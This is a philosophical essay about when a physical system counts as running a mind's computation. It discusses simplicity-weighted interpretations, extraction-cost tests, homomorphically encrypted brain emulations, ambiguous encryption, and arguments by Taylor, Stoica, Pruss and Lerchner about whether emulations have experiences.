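An extractor may do only some of the computing, so a test could also give a graded answer. Brian Tomasik, in an essay on his website Reducing Suffering, proposes counting every interpretation of a physical system at once and giving simpler ones more weight:

moral value of p = the sum, over all interpretations i, of V(c(p, i)) × w(p, i)

Here c(p, i) is the computation that the system p performs under interpretation i, V is that computation's moral value, and w is the weight of the interpretation. The weights for any one system add up to 1. Tomasik suggests making w proportional to 2^(-K), so that each extra bit of K halves the weight. K is the interpretation's *description length*, or Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that turns a full description of the physical system into a description of the computation's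 states.

The wheel's four labels take up 8 bits, ignoring the fixed overhead of a program. A list of the clock's readings for four inputs contains five two-bit numbers, or 10 bits, so the clock's interpretation gets a quarter of the weight of the wheel's. For 100 inputs, a plain list would take 202 bits. Storing the inputs and the eight-entry rule instead takes 116 bits, which is still 108 more than the wheel needs, so the weight of the clock's interpretation is smaller than that of the wheel's by a factor of about 3 × 10^32.

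Contrived interpretations get high weights if the run is short, as the four-input run illustrates and Tomasik admits. Very simple computations also get high weights. For example, any physical process implements a machine that changes state once, if we divide the process into "before" and "after". Tomasik considers accepting that such computations might outweigh human minds in moral importance because there are so many of them.

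*A Simplicity Criterion for Physical Computation* (Millhouse, 2019) also ranks interpretations by description length, but requires them to get the counterfactuals right too. *Virtual Machines and Real Implementations* (Millhouse, 2018) explains that the criterion judges an interpretation's length relative to the machine's complexity. This seems to be an improvement, because a ten-bit extractor could contain most of the counter but almost nothing of Vera.

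A commenter on Manheim's *Refuting Searle’s wall, Putnam’s rock, and Johnson’s popcorn* suggests a similar ratio. The commenter would find the shortest program that produces a record of one second of brain activity using a record of a sandstorm, then divide its length by that of the shortest program that does so without the sandstorm record. A result near 0 would suggest that the sand really was emulating the brain, but the commenter expects one closer to 1.

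Description length doesn't count running time, which is a serious weakness. Suppose a switched-off hard disk contains Vera's scan, her emulation program and a list of inputs. "Run the program on this disk" is a short instruction, so the disk would score close to 0 on the commenter's ratio, even though nothing is running. An extractor that followed the instruction would have to do all of Vera's thinking. Aaronson mentions a version of Kolmogorov complexity that also counts time and memory, and a graded test seems to need something like it.

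The length also depends on the programming language. Switching languages can lengthen the shortest program by at most a fixed amount, roughly the length of a program that translates one language into the other. This amount hardly matters for very long descriptions, but it could matter a great deal in a single case. For example, a language might have a one-symbol command that runs Vera's emulation. An extractor written in that language could interpret a stone as running her emulation in only a few bits, and the fixed amount would then be about the length of the emulation program. That language is obviously rigged, but even between two reasonable languages, a difference of 20 bits would change a weight by a factor of about a million.

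### Short runs and work done in the past

Any finite run fits in a finite list, so theorems about how the amount of computation grows with the size of a problem don't strictly apply to it. Aaronson discusses the same difficulty with chess. The number of steps needed for perfect play grows exponentially as the board gets larger, but on the usual 8 × 8 board it is fixed at about 10^60. He replies that growth rates have usually turned out to be a good guide to particular cases. Relying on them is sensible when studying algorithms, but it gives weaker support to a claim about one hour of Vera's life.

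In the comments on steven0461's blog post *Taking Occam Seriously* (2009), Silas Barta pointed out that an interpreter which finds a word processor in random motion must keep expanding as time passes, while a computer's screen and keyboard do not. Paul Almond, whose essays were the subject of the post, replied that we might care about only ten seconds, and that the object might not be random. A clock supports his second point, because if a rule fixes Vera's inputs in advance, the instruction "run Vera for as many steps as the clock has ticked" has a fixed length. But the work of carrying out that instruction grows with every tick, while the work of reading her present state from a running computer does not. Even ten seconds would take 10,000 steps at the rate assumed earlier.

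Another objection is that somebody might have done this work long ago. A commenter on Manheim's post argues that a finished mapping is inert, so if anything is thinking now, it must be the rock or the bag of popcorn. Manheim answers that nerve impulses take milliseconds to reach his fingers, but that doesn't mean his fingers are thinking when he types. If compiling a list of Vera's states gave her any experiences, it seems right to say she had them while the list was being compiled. But since a mapping can exist without anyone having worked it out, the test has to measure how much work it would take to compute the mapping from scratch, no matter who did it or when.

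Petroncini uses the contrast between a processor and Putnam's rock to propose a timing test. A genuine mapping is one that we can state before running the computation and independently of it. People who build computers already work this way, according to *What does it mean for a system to compute?* (2025). The test excludes a list of answers compiled afterward, but it doesn't exclude the idle stone, because anyone could write the instruction "apply the rule to every input" beforehand.

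### Whether efficiency belongs to the carrier

Efficiency matters to somebody who wants an answer, and it seems odd that Vera's pain should depend on how convenient it is to read her thoughts. But Aaronson considers his criterion independent of any observer, because whether a more efficient program exists is a mathematical question with the same answer even if nobody wants to play chess.

This meets part of the objection, but the test also needs a reasonable way of writing down the waterfall's states, since an unreasonable one could itself contain the chess moves. Aaronson replies that every computational problem comes with assumptions about encoding. Factoring a number is trivial if the number is given as a list of its prime factors, but nobody would call that problem factoring. People who pose problems can settle the encoding by convention, but it is less clear what would settle it for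 an experience. *Computation in Context* (2024) accepts that a system implements a computation only relative to a scheme for labelling its states, but argues that there can be non-arbitrary grounds for choosing a scheme.

Tomasik offers a way to connect the amount of computing the extractor does to the carrier's behaviour. If a model of a dog's brain shows that the dog is thirsty, we can predict that it will go to its water bowl, but interpreting the molecules in a wall as the same thirsty dog doesn't help us predict where the molecules will move next. When the extractor does all the computing, the model's states have no bearing on what the carrier does. Heavy computing by the extractor may therefore be a sign that the carrier lacks the relevant causal structure, and a functionalist can use it as evidence without claiming that efficiency produces experience.

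The commenter who doubts that Manheim has refuted anything fairly points out that a criterion that rules out some interpretations doesn't give us an objective way of choosing among the rest. Manheim's reply, that he can recognise something that isn't on fire without being able to define fire, is enough to dismiss the stone.

### Experience by degrees

Under a strict cut-off, an extractor might count as too complex once it is longer than the mind it finds. Almond objects that a mind of 10^21 bits would then exist if a program of 10^21 bits could find it, but not if the program needed one more bit. Barta compares the longer program to a computer whose buyer has to check every answer by hand. Almond agrees that he would want his money back, but says he would also want it back if the program were one bit shorter than the mind.

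Almond prefers to say that a mind that is harder to find has less "measure". Its experience would be the same, but you should think it less likely that you are that mind. Suppose there are two emulations of you, one about to see a red ball and the other a blue one, and somebody makes the second slightly harder to find each day. Almond thinks your expectation of seeing blue should decline gradually, not vanish on a particular day.

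Leuenberger (2021), in *The Substrate-Prior of Consciousness*, applies similar reasoning to uploads. He imagines a philosopher who can't tell whether he is the original or a copy running in software, and compares the shortest programs that would extract each one's experience from the history of the universe. Shorter programs get more weight, and the copy's program needs extra instructions to find the simulated neurons beneath the layers of software. If these add only 20 bits, the philosopher is about a million times more likely to be the original, and Leuenberger expects real software to add many more. He treats the weights as quantities of consciousness and concludes that a realistic digital emulation would be far less conscious than a brain, though one running on hardware built to resemble neurons might be more conscious than other emulations. *Does SI Disfavor Computationalism?* discusses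 a related argument that simplicity favours theories which read experience directly from physical states, but finds the conclusion hard to accept.

Leuenberger's conclusion is hard to believe because it seems to imply that moving Vera's emulation onto a simulated machine inside the same computer could reduce her experience to almost nothing, while she continued to think and talk as before. Chalmers used the fading qualia argument to discredit a very similar outcome.

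Tomasik can accept degrees more easily, because he thinks consciousness is something we attribute to physical systems, much as we decide which objects to call tables. Someone who thinks there is a fact about whether Vera is in pain could instead treat implementation as vague. Millhouse's notion of implementation also comes in degrees, though he has considered adding a threshold. Vagueness seems to be the option with the fewest problems. A table of labels and a complete model of a brain are so different that we can tell them apart without knowing exactly where the boundary between them is.

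### Results for the six cases

| Case | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Running emulation | Passes, because a modest extractor can read the states without computing them; simplicity weighting may still rank it far below a brain |
| Recording played back | Passes for the recorded run, because the answers are already on the strip; fails if it must also help with other inputs |
| Clock | Fails, because it saves only the work of keeping time |
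| Idle object, with the input history | Fails, because its contribution is zero, or only the storage of the inputs |
| Encrypted emulation, key lost | Unclear, because the extractor is costly even though the carrier works hard |
| Nothing physical | Fails, because there is no carrier to save any work |

The running emulation does better on this test than on the test for separate parts. Virtual memory moves its data around, but an extractor can follow the pointers, and *Virtual Machines and Real Implementations* argues that critics have exaggerated how much complexity such features add. This test can't replace the counterfactual condition, because a recording of correct answers also saves the extractor a great deal of work on the one run it contains.

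## An encrypted emulation whose key is lost

The cost test gave no clear result for an encrypted emulation whose key is lost. In *Could a Quantum Computer Have Subjective Experience?*, Aaronson credits this thought experiment to his former student Andy Drucker. Somebody encrypts a simulation of your brain, runs it, and hides the only copy of the key in another galaxy. To everyone in our galaxy, the machine seems to be turning random strings into other random strings. Drucker asks whether it is also producing your consciousness.

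### A counter with a secret key

To encrypt the four-state counter, we pick a secret number k from 0 to 3 and store c = s + k in place of the true count s, with arithmetic wrapping from 3 back to 0. The machine adds 1 to c on input 1 and leaves c alone on input 0. The true count changes by the same amount, so c − k always equals s, although the machine contains neither s nor k.

Suppose k is 3 and the count starts at 0. The machine then starts at 3, and the inputs 1, 0, 1, 1 take it through 3, 0, 0, 1, 2. Subtracting 3 from each number gives 0, 1, 1, 2, 3, as it should. Somebody who had lost the key could try all four:

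| Key tried | Readings |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3, 0, 0, 1, 2 |
| 1 | 2, 3, 3, 0, 1 |
| 2 | 1, 2, 2, 3, 0 |
| 3 | 0, 1, 1, 2, 3 |

Every row follows the counter's rule, and the rows differ only in their starting count. Unless we know the starting count, we can't determine which row is right, however much computing we do.

The method works only because the rule treats all four counts alike. If the counter stopped at 3 instead of returning to 0, a machine with k = 3 would have to stop at 2, and anyone who saw it stop there could work out the key. The method also fails for multiplication, because multiplying two encrypted numbers, s + k and t + k, gives st + k(s + t) + k², and subtracting the key from that doesn't give st.

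### How real schemes differ

A *fully* homomorphic scheme lets a machine both add and multiply encrypted bits, which is enough for any computation. The cryptographer Craig Gentry found the first one. Aaronson explains in *My long, complexity-theoretic journey* that Gentry's scheme uses lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) and randomness, so encrypting the same bit twice gives different results. The randomness matters because van Dam, Hallgren and Ip showed in 2002 that a quantum computer could break any fully homomorphic scheme without it.

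Unlike the encrypted counter, a real machine holds a trace of its key. A commenter in *[LINK] Could a Quantum Computer Have Subjective Experience?*, a forum thread about Aaronson's talk, points out that schemes like Gentry's use a public key at every step, along with an encrypted copy of the secret key. Many lattice schemes hide the secret in a list of slightly inaccurate equations. FBK's *Appendix* on lattice problems notes that when there are many more equations than unknowns, probably only one solution fits. So a computer with unlimited power could recover the secret key from the machine itself, although no feasible computer could.

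Nearly all wrong keys also produce noise. By the earlier estimate, one state of Vera's brain takes up 120 terabytes, or about 10^15 bits. Even a million-bit key can decrypt it into at most 2^1,000,000 different strings, out of about 2^(10^15) possible strings of that length. Hardly any of the possible strings describe a brain, and fewer still lead to a string that describes the same brain a millisecond later. If wrong keys in effect pick strings at random, almost certainly none of them would yield a second mind.

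### What it costs to read the machine

With the key, Vera's extractor only has to decrypt each state and report it, because the machine does all the computation that the emulation's thinking requires. Without the key, how much computation the extractor needs depends on whether we count the search for the key.

If a 128-bit key can only be found by guessing, the search takes about 1.7 × 10^38 guesses on average. Simulating Vera for an hour from scratch takes about 4 × 10^20 updates to her synapses. If a guess takes about as much computation as an update, finding the key is about 4 × 10^17 times as much work as simulating that hour from scratch. By that measure the encrypted emulation is worse than the idle stone, which doesn't add to the work of simulating her.

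That verdict seems wrong. The stone's extractor has to compute every new thought, while the search for the key happens only once. If the machine ran for 45 trillion years, even this search would save more computation than it used, not counting decryption. More importantly, the key contains no information about Vera, and the same key could just as well decrypt a tax return.

The test counted past work to stop anyone from hiding Vera's thoughts in a ready-made list, but a 128-bit key is far too short to hide them. The test could therefore give the extractor some information without counting the work of producing it, provided the information is tiny compared with the mind in question. Complexity theorists call such information *advice*. The encrypted emulation would then pass and the stone would still fail. This wouldn't work for the counter, because two bits of advice could hold its entire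 state.

Another commenter in the same thread weights interpretations by simplicity, and thinks an encrypted mind is conscious but that its "measure" shrinks exponentially as the key gets longer. A 128-bit key would cut it by a factor of about 3 × 10^38. But this assumes that the shortest program that extracts the mind has to contain the key. Since description length ignores running time, the program could instead try every key until one fits the public key, and that instruction is about equally short whatever the key's length. The penalty would then mostly disappear, unless the weighting also counted running time.

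### Taylor's argument

In *homomorphically encrypted consciousness and its implications*, Jessica Taylor argues that the encrypted emulation is probably conscious. She assumes that every physical state of the universe goes with exactly one mental state, by which she mainly means the facts about what minds believe. This assumption doesn't imply that physics causes minds, or that anybody could work out the mental state from the physical one.

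She starts by assuming that an ordinary computer running a brain emulation can be conscious. One of her reasons is the fading qualia argument. Another is that if we knew digital computers couldn't be conscious, we would also know that we aren't living in a computer simulation, and she finds it presumptuous to conclude that from the philosophy of mind.

If somebody encrypts the emulation and keeps the key beside it, Taylor regards the encryption as one more layer of software, much like the simulated machines on which programs already run. She imagines a company that encrypts its emulated workers, hoping to get the work done without anyone having to experience it. The workers might write papers about consciousness, which the company would decrypt and find as good as ever. Taylor thinks the company would be getting something from nothing if no experience had gone into the papers.

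Next, somebody moves the key away from the machine, one centimetre at a time, until it is a light-year away. If this ended the experience, it would have to either stop suddenly at a particular centimetre or fade while the machine ran exactly as before. The company could also fetch the key afterwards and decrypt the same papers.

Finally, somebody destroys the distant key. If that ended the experience, what the emulation felt would depend directly on an event a light-year away that had no effect on the machine. It would also be odd if the experience stopped when the key was destroyed and resumed when somebody later guessed it. Guessing keys is too unlike the original computation to be what produces the experience.

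A story in the forum thread on Aaronson's talk makes a similar point. Two encrypted programs of the same design each work on the question "Are you conscious?" One returns a convincing proof that it is. The other's user ruins his key by getting it wet and can no longer read anything the program produces. It is hard to believe that this accident affected what the program felt. The commenter concludes that the key lets us prove the program is conscious but doesn't make it conscious.

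Moving and destroying the key seem to be the safest steps in the argument, because a key in a drawer is even more idle than Olympia's spare machines, which at least stand ready to take over. The step that needs the most support is encryption with the key nearby. Someone who excludes the stone by requiring natural physical states has a reason to reject this step, because the encrypted states that count as "this neuron is firing" have nothing obvious in common, wherever the key is. But they would then have to say that encrypting Vera could end her experience without changing any of her answers, which is the kind of claim Chalmers's argument is meant to make hard to accept.

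### What physics does not efficiently determine

If Taylor is right so far, someone who knew the complete physical state of the universe still couldn't work out in polynomial time what the encrypted mind was experiencing. The mind itself would know, and it might also know the answer to a problem that nobody outside could feasibly solve.

Aaronson's *On black holes, holography, the Quantum Extended Church-Turing Thesis, fully homomorphic encryption* describes an example by Daniel Gottesman. Alice has encrypted emails and the public key, which can encrypt but not decrypt. She uploads her brain, encrypts the emulation with the public key, and has it read the emails from inside the encryption. If the emulation is conscious, it seems that Alice has now read them. But decrypting the answer would take exponential time, and if she escaped by running the whole computation backwards, she would forget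 what she had read. Aaronson suspects that few people would think this challenges any claim about the power of computers in our universe. From the outside, it is an ordinary computation, and the puzzle is which physical systems count as Alice.

One might object that the universe's *history* does reveal the key, since somebody once generated it. Taylor replies that present experience shouldn't depend directly on the distant past, and that the encrypted state could in principle have arisen by chance, without anyone making a key.

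All this assumes encryption that quantum computers can't break. In November 2026 Anthropic published a quantum attack on some structured-lattice problems. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) notes that the attack takes quasi-polynomial time, which is still more than polynomial, and that Anthropic found no better attack on unstructured lattices. According to CryptoPotato's *Vitalik Buterin Wants New Cryptography After Anthropic’s Lattice Papers*, the Ethereum co-founder says the results affect the efficient homomorphic schemes but not a much slower one called GSW. Taylor's assumption therefore still looks reasonable.

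### Three ways out

Taylor sees three possible conclusions. She finds it least intuitive that mind exceeds reality, meaning that even complete knowledge of everything real, not just of physics, wouldn't efficiently reveal the experience. An encrypted Vera would see a table in front of her, but the table's appearance would be more like a mathematical fact that is hard to compute. It would be as if an enormous extra computation, taking place nowhere in reality, were producing her experience.

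Reality might instead have more computing power than physics does. We could break codes used by creatures in a simple simulated world, and whatever underlies our universe might be able to break our codes. Taylor thinks this option has the fewest conceptual problems. But it contradicts strict physicalism, and it doesn't explain why we find ourselves in a universe limited to quantum computing if something more powerful underlies it.

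Or reality might contain more information than physics does. There might be real high-level facts, such as what Vera believes, that nobody could efficiently work out from facts about particles. Strict physicalism would again be false, and so would strict reductionism, because the physical description would leave out something that exists. Taylor is unsure which of the three is right, but tentatively thinks it is one of the last two.

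The first option seems easier to accept than she suggests. Physical facts can determine what Vera experiences even if no one can quickly work it out from them, just as a large number determines its prime factors. The encrypted machine already runs the computation that produces her thoughts, so only an outsider who wants to know what they are has to do the extra work of finding the key. In the comments on Taylor's post, J Bostock also prefers this option, and sees no reason why someone who knew the physical state of his brain should be able to compute its contents efficiently.

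Taylor could reply that an experience is unlike a prime factor because somebody already has access to it. This difference is real, but it doesn't show that everyone must be able to access the experience. Vera has access to her own thoughts just by having them, without decrypting her machine.

### Replies about causal structure and knowledge

Bostock also suggests that the encrypted mind may be easier to read than it looks. Encryption is a reversible map from one set of states to another. If an all-knowing observer could understand an ordinary brain by building a causal model of it, perhaps the observer could build the same model from the encrypted states. Taylor answers that the encryption presumably makes it infeasible to find the right abstractions.

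They seem to be right about different things. A functionalist needs the causal structure to be there, and it is, because changing the encrypted value of one component changes the encrypted values that depend on it as it should. But an observer also has to find that structure. Someone studying an ordinary brain can compare its activity with what reaches the eyes and ears, and can notice when it returns to a similar state. Encryption hides the inputs, and randomness makes even identical states look different. So Bostock's suggestion is good support for the claim that the machine implements Vera's model, but it gives us little hope of reading her thoughts.

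Another commenter, Adele Lopez, thinks consciousness is a distraction. A simulated robot with sensors and basic reasoning would also "know" facts about its surroundings, and encrypting it would raise the same questions. She would choose among the possible mappings by how simple they are. Taylor agrees that her own argument is mainly about beliefs. The robot example makes the last two ways out harder to accept, because few people would give up strict physicalism over an encrypted robot.

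Vanessa Kosoy, commenting on Aaronson's post about Gottesman's example, argues that Alice would experience nothing inside the encryption. In the theory Kosoy uses, the universe is running a program only if the universe's physical history would have been different had the program produced different outputs. What would have been different depends on Alice's own model of the world. Without the key, the encrypted states look random to Alice and she can't predict how her possible actions would affect them, so she shouldn't expect to experience anything. Kosoy makes an exception if Alice knows the key or could find it by brute force. The argument is only an informal sketch of a proof, but the exception already seems hard to accept, because whether Alice could feel pain inside the encryption would depend on whether she had memorised the key beforehand.

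Aaronson explores a view on which Taylor's argument fails at the start. He suggests that a conscious system may have to keep amplifying microscopic fluctuations into permanent large-scale records. Encryption would scramble a program's data but not those fluctuations, which would remain "in the clear" and leak information. He presents this as speculation and says he takes it up more from intellectual obligation than from conviction. On this view, an ordinary digital emulation of Vera, whose program we can copy exactly and run again, would also lack experience, so the view doesn't single out the encrypted case.

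### The argument from ambiguous encryption

Wegloop and Vach, in *Ambiguous encryption implies that consciousness cannot be simulated*, use homomorphic encryption to reach nearly the opposite conclusion from Taylor's. Their scheme encrypts a bit x as x + pq, where p is a secret prime and q is any nonzero whole number. To decrypt the result, we divide by p and take the remainder. They acknowledge that this simplified scheme isn't secure, but it allows any computation.

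It also allows one encrypted message to have two meanings. The number 10 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 3 and 0 when divided by 5, so it decrypts to 1 with the key 3 and to 0 with the key 5. The number 16 decrypts to 1 with either key. If a machine multiplies 10 by 16 to compute AND, it gets 160, which decrypts to 1 with the key 3 and 0 with the key 5. Both answers are right, since 1 AND 1 is 1, and 0 AND 1 is 0. For any two messages of the same length, someone can choose the values of q so that one list of numbers encrypts both.

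Now suppose a program responds to any film exactly as Vera would. Wegloop and Vach assume, in order to refute it, that any process which responds as she would also has the experiences she would have. In one film somebody asks her name, and in another a cat plays with yarn. The argument then goes as follows:

1. Encrypt the film of the question with one key, run the program on the encrypted film, and decrypt the output with the same key. The whole process responds as Vera would to the question, so it has the experience of being asked her name.
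2. Encrypt the film of the cat with another key, chosen along with the values of q so that the encrypted film is the same list of numbers. By the same reasoning, running the program and decrypting the output gives the experience of watching a cat.
3. The program runs on the same numbers both times. If experience depends only on the program and its input, and not on how somebody prepared the input, both runs have the same experience.
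4. Being asked your name is nothing like watching a cat, so the assumption is false.

Someone could reject the third step by saying that the history of the input matters. Wegloop and Vach reply that the same numbers could have come from a random number generator, and nobody could say which history would produce the right experience. They conclude that uploading won't in general give a computer experiences like the original person's, though physically replicating a brain still might.

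### Trying the argument on the counter

The encrypted counter seems well suited to this argument, because all four keys are consistent with its states. With the key 3, a starting state of 3 encrypts a count of 0, and with the key 1 it encrypts a count of 2. Either way, the machine goes through 3, 0, 0, 1, 2. If a counter at 0 felt different from a counter at 2, we would get the same contradiction.

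But functionalism gives us no reason to think it would. The counter's rule treats all four states alike, and the counter has no outputs to distinguish them. If a lamp came on whenever the true count was 3, the states would have different roles, but the lamp would also reveal the key. With k = 3, for example, the lamp would come on whenever the machine was at 2, which would rule out the other three keys.

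Fitting Vera's two different films into one encrypted message takes space. A stored number that can represent any pair of bits needs at least four possible values, so it takes up at least as much memory as the two bits would separately. The number 10 in effect stores the pair (1, 0), and when the machine multiplies it by 16, it performs two AND operations at once. The machine is therefore running two emulations in shared memory, one hearing a question and the other watching a cat, and it would be no contradiction for it to produce both experiences.

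Wegloop and Vach consider this reply. They say that if a computation creates every experience it can be interpreted as simulating, then ordinary physical processes create vast numbers of experiences. Their example is a shaking box of sand. If the box has twice as many measurable bits as we need, we can probably pick out a set of bits that matches the program's input at the start and its output soon afterwards.

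The sand is a much weaker case than the encrypted program. Like the clock, it matches only one run, whereas the program's two keys work for any input that could be encrypted with them. A functionalist who accepts the counterfactual condition can therefore say that the encrypted program has two experiences without saying that the sand has any. The assumption that Wegloop and Vach refute is also closer to behaviourism than to functionalism, because it concerns only a program's responses. They allow that there could be some other reason to connect a particular program with a particular experience.

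Their scheme also quickly becomes impractical. In their example, ten simple operations on nine numbers no larger than 16 produce −1,223,600,000. Multiplying two numbers of similar size roughly doubles the number of digits, so an emulation of an hour of Vera's thoughts would soon run out of room for the numbers, as Chalmers's copying machine runs out of room.

An ambiguous message is harder to build in an encryption scheme that people might actually use. The commenter who described the public key's role in the thread on Aaronson's talk also suggests that if a machine could continue a simulation indefinitely without a public key, and its secret keys were as long as the simulated state, every possible key might reveal a different valid history. A machine doing work proportional to N would then be running 2^N simulations. In a real scheme, the machine uses a public key at every step, and that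 key normally fits only one secret key. An encrypted Vera would therefore have one correct reading, even after everyone had lost the secret key.

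## Whether there is a fact about which computation a machine runs

Even an unencrypted machine can have several correct interpretations. For example, suppose a logic gate has two input wires and one output wire, each at a high or low voltage. The output is high only when both inputs are high.

| First input | Second input | Output | If high means 1 | If high means 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| low | low | low | 0, 0 gives 0 | 1, 1 gives 1 |
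| low | high | low | 0, 1 gives 0 | 1, 0 gives 1 |
| high | low | low | 1, 0 gives 0 | 0, 1 gives 1 |
| high | high | high | 1, 1 gives 1 | 0, 0 gives 0 |

If high means 1, the gate outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1, so it computes AND. If high means 0, it outputs 1 whenever at least one input is 1, so it computes OR. Both readings pass the earlier tests, since each is right for all four combinations of inputs, gives every variable its own wire, and needs an extractor with only two labels. Engineers usually let high mean 1, but the opposite convention would work just as well.

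Relabelling a gate changes only which logical function we say it computes. Everything physical stays the same, including how the gate would respond to inputs it never receives and how it affects whatever is connected to it.

### What relabelling can't change

Stoica (2023), in *Does a computer think if no one is around to see it?*, chooses the labels for each wire separately. With two choices for each of three wires, a gate like this one has eight readings, and each is a different function. These are only half of the sixteen functions of two bits. XOR is not among them, because this gate gives the same output for three of the four input combinations, while XOR gives each output for two.

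The two-wheel counter is ambiguous in the same way. If we swap the labels 0 and 1 on both wheels, a count of 0 becomes 3, 1 becomes 2, 2 becomes 1, and 3 becomes 0. A run that read 0, 1, 1, 2, 3 now reads 3, 2, 2, 1, 0, so under the new labels the wheels are counting down, and they still pass every check.

So it is a fact about the gate that it computes any of these eight functions and none of the other eight. Multiple correct readings of one machine are a problem for a functionalist only if they would imply different experiences.

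### Many minds in one computer

Stoica argues that they would. He considers a computer that keeps its input in memory, so two runs on different inputs can never merge, and that has a clock that never returns to an earlier setting, so no run can repeat a state. We can therefore swap the labels of any two runs from start to finish, and the new labels will still follow the program's rule.

Suppose the four-state counter has such a clock, and a memory that holds four inputs from the start. We read its run on 1, 0, 1, 1 as the run on 1, 1, 0, 0, and vice versa. When the counter ends the first of these runs at 3, the new reading puts it at 2. The new reading follows the counter's rules in all sixteen possible runs, so the counterfactual condition doesn't exclude it. About 87 billion readings swap these two runs, because we can also shuffle the other fourteen in any way.

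Stoica illustrates the result with a program that helps two friends share six coins worth 60 cents in total. The program checks only the split in which the first friend gets everything, and finds a difference of 60 cents between their shares. That answer can be re-read as the difference for any of the 64 possible splits. For example, if the first friend hands over a 5-cent coin and a 25-cent coin, subtracting twice 30 cents from 60 gives 0, so the split is fair. He takes this as proof that the computer was checking all 64 splits in parallel.

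That seems wrong, because the re-reading does most of the arithmetic for the new split. Stoica's general recipe for a re-reading amounts to running the program backwards to its starting state, changing the input, and running it forwards again. He replies that he applies the combined transformation all at once, without undoing and redoing the steps. This is true of the coins, where the program only adds, but there is no reason to expect a similar shortcut for a mind. He also admits that each split needs its own transformation, so the time it takes to extract all the answers is proportional to their number. By the cost test, the extractor is responsible for most of these extra computations.

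Stoica also rejects another way to exclude his re-readings, which is to require that computations have matching parts. He argues that this requirement would make universal computers impossible, because a universal computer can simulate machines built quite differently from itself. But the two-stage version of the parts test allows for such simulations. An ordinary simulation has some counterpart for each part of the simulated machine, even if the counterpart moves around in memory, while a reading that swaps whole runs generally doesn't.

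Stoica then imagines an AI that checks splits for many clients and adds a remark about the number that comes up, for example that seven reminds it of Snow White. Each client encrypts a different request with a personal key, and by chance all the encrypted requests are identical. The AI runs once, and each client decrypts the output into a correct answer with its own remark. Stoica concludes that if a computer has a mind, it has many, none of them aware of the others. He also says that an AI trained on the history of our world could equally count as trained on the history of the Star Wars universe.

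He then argues that your own mind probably isn't a computation. If a brain supported every mind that some re-reading could find in it, most of those minds would have wildly inconsistent beliefs, because there are far more ways to be inconsistent than consistent. But your beliefs are reasonably consistent. This argument gives every re-reading equal weight. Someone who weights readings by simplicity, as Tomasik does, would give the contrived minds almost no weight, and someone who applies the cost test would not count them at all.

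### Counting minds

Pruss (2004), in *Functionalism and the Number of Minds*, describes a case where functionalism seems to imply an extra mind without any elaborate decoding. Suppose the universe contains one thinking being, and somebody makes an exact duplicate far away with the same history. We can treat each part of the original and the matching part of the duplicate as one larger part, which is in a given state when both halves are, and is "broken" if they ever differ. They never do, so the combined system has the same functional organisation and history as the original. Functionalism therefore seems to imply that there are three minds, although there are obviously only two.

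One objection is that two distant beings don't make up a single system. Pruss answers with a series of small changes, like those in the fading qualia argument. He starts with one electronic mind and places a duplicate beside every chip and wire. He paints one of each pair red and the other blue. Then he cuts through the junctions one at a time, until red chips connect only to red wires and blue chips only to blue. By the end there are two separate minds that share their inputs and outputs, but no single cut seems to destroy the mind that was there at the start.

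Someone might also object that "broken" is only a label, since both halves would keep working if they differed. So Pruss adds observers who would blow up both copies at the first disagreement. They never have to act, and he finds it implausible that they could create a third mind just by watching, or end one by falling asleep.

Some existing computers that have to be very reliable run two processors in step and halt if the results differ. If Vera's emulation ran on such a machine, a functionalist would have to say how many Veras there were. A natural rule is not to count a system if a smaller part of it already runs the same computation. That rule gives the right answer for the finished pair, but it works less well for Pruss's intermediate stages, where any mixture of red and blue chips would be enough to run the computation.

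Pruss concludes that standard functionalism is false. He allows that a version requiring each part to have a unified essence might survive, and that his argument works only for deterministic minds. But everyone who thinks that brains have minds faces a milder form of the problem. The part of Vera's brain that leaves out one particular neuron could presumably think too, and there is such a part for every neuron, yet nobody infers that she has billions of minds. The argument is better evidence that functionalists lack a good way of counting minds than that an emulation would have no experiences.

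### No agreed list of computations

Michael Johnson makes a more general objection. A given computation can be built in many ways, a given physical system can be interpreted as computing in many ways, and he sees no privileged rule for choosing among them. Even with a complete physical description of a machine, we would have no agreed way to list the computations it runs. If there is a definite fact about what Vera feels, it is hard to see how it could depend on whether a particular computation is on that list.

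The forum post *Computational functionalism probably can’t explain phenomenal consciousness* similarly argues that computation is a fuzzy feature of how we describe a system, while experience is a feature of the system itself. Its author, whose confidence in computational functionalism fell from about 80% to about 30%, worries about a future full of emulations that everyone believes are conscious but that feel nothing. The post does not rule out conscious AI, because a machine might have whatever does produce experience.

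The tests in the earlier sections are attempts to supply the missing rule. None is complete, but they give the same result in enough cases to suggest that the choice isn't arbitrary. A theory could also tie the relevant computation to one kind of physical process, such as the electromagnetic fields that neurons produce. That would leave fewer interpretations to choose from, but an ordinary computer might then be unable to run the computation.

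### Lerchner's argument

A researcher at Google DeepMind has drawn a more radical conclusion. Lerchner (2026), in *The Abstraction Fallacy*, argues that a machine doesn't compute anything until somebody interprets it. His argument goes roughly as follows:

1. Physical change in a machine is continuous. Circuits settle into stable voltages, but a stable voltage is not yet a symbol.
2. A computation is a series of steps between symbols from a finite set. It therefore exists only if somebody treats a whole range of physical states as the same symbol.
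3. Only a being with experiences can do this. The symbols have to stand for concepts, and a being forms concepts by picking out what its experiences have in common.
4. Computation therefore presupposes experience and can't be what produces it.
5. What a symbol stands for has no effect on the machine. A logic gate switches because a voltage crosses a threshold, not because anything hurts.
6. So a program that simulates a mind doesn't thereby have experiences. They would require the physical processes that make up experience.

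To support the second premise, Lerchner describes a device that steps through a series of voltages. Somebody could read the series as a melody, the same melody backwards, or stock prices, and nothing in the voltages favours any of these readings.

On this view, no upload that consists of running a program has experiences, whether or not the scan destroyed the brain. A robot body wouldn't help, because the program would still be handling numbers that stand for what the sensors detect. Gradual replacement also fails if the chips copy only the neurons' electrical signals, because it removes the living chemistry on which Lerchner thinks experience depends. Even the emulation that really runs on an ordinary computer then has no more experience than the clock or the stone. If the computer did feel something, it would be because of its materials, whether it was running Vera or a spreadsheet.

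Lerchner denies only that running a program could make an artificial system conscious. He agrees that such a system could be conscious if it had the right physical constitution. A LessWrong reply, *Computation enables action*, therefore doesn't contradict him when it calls it absurd to think that conscious machines are impossible, on the grounds that there is nothing magical about biological brains.

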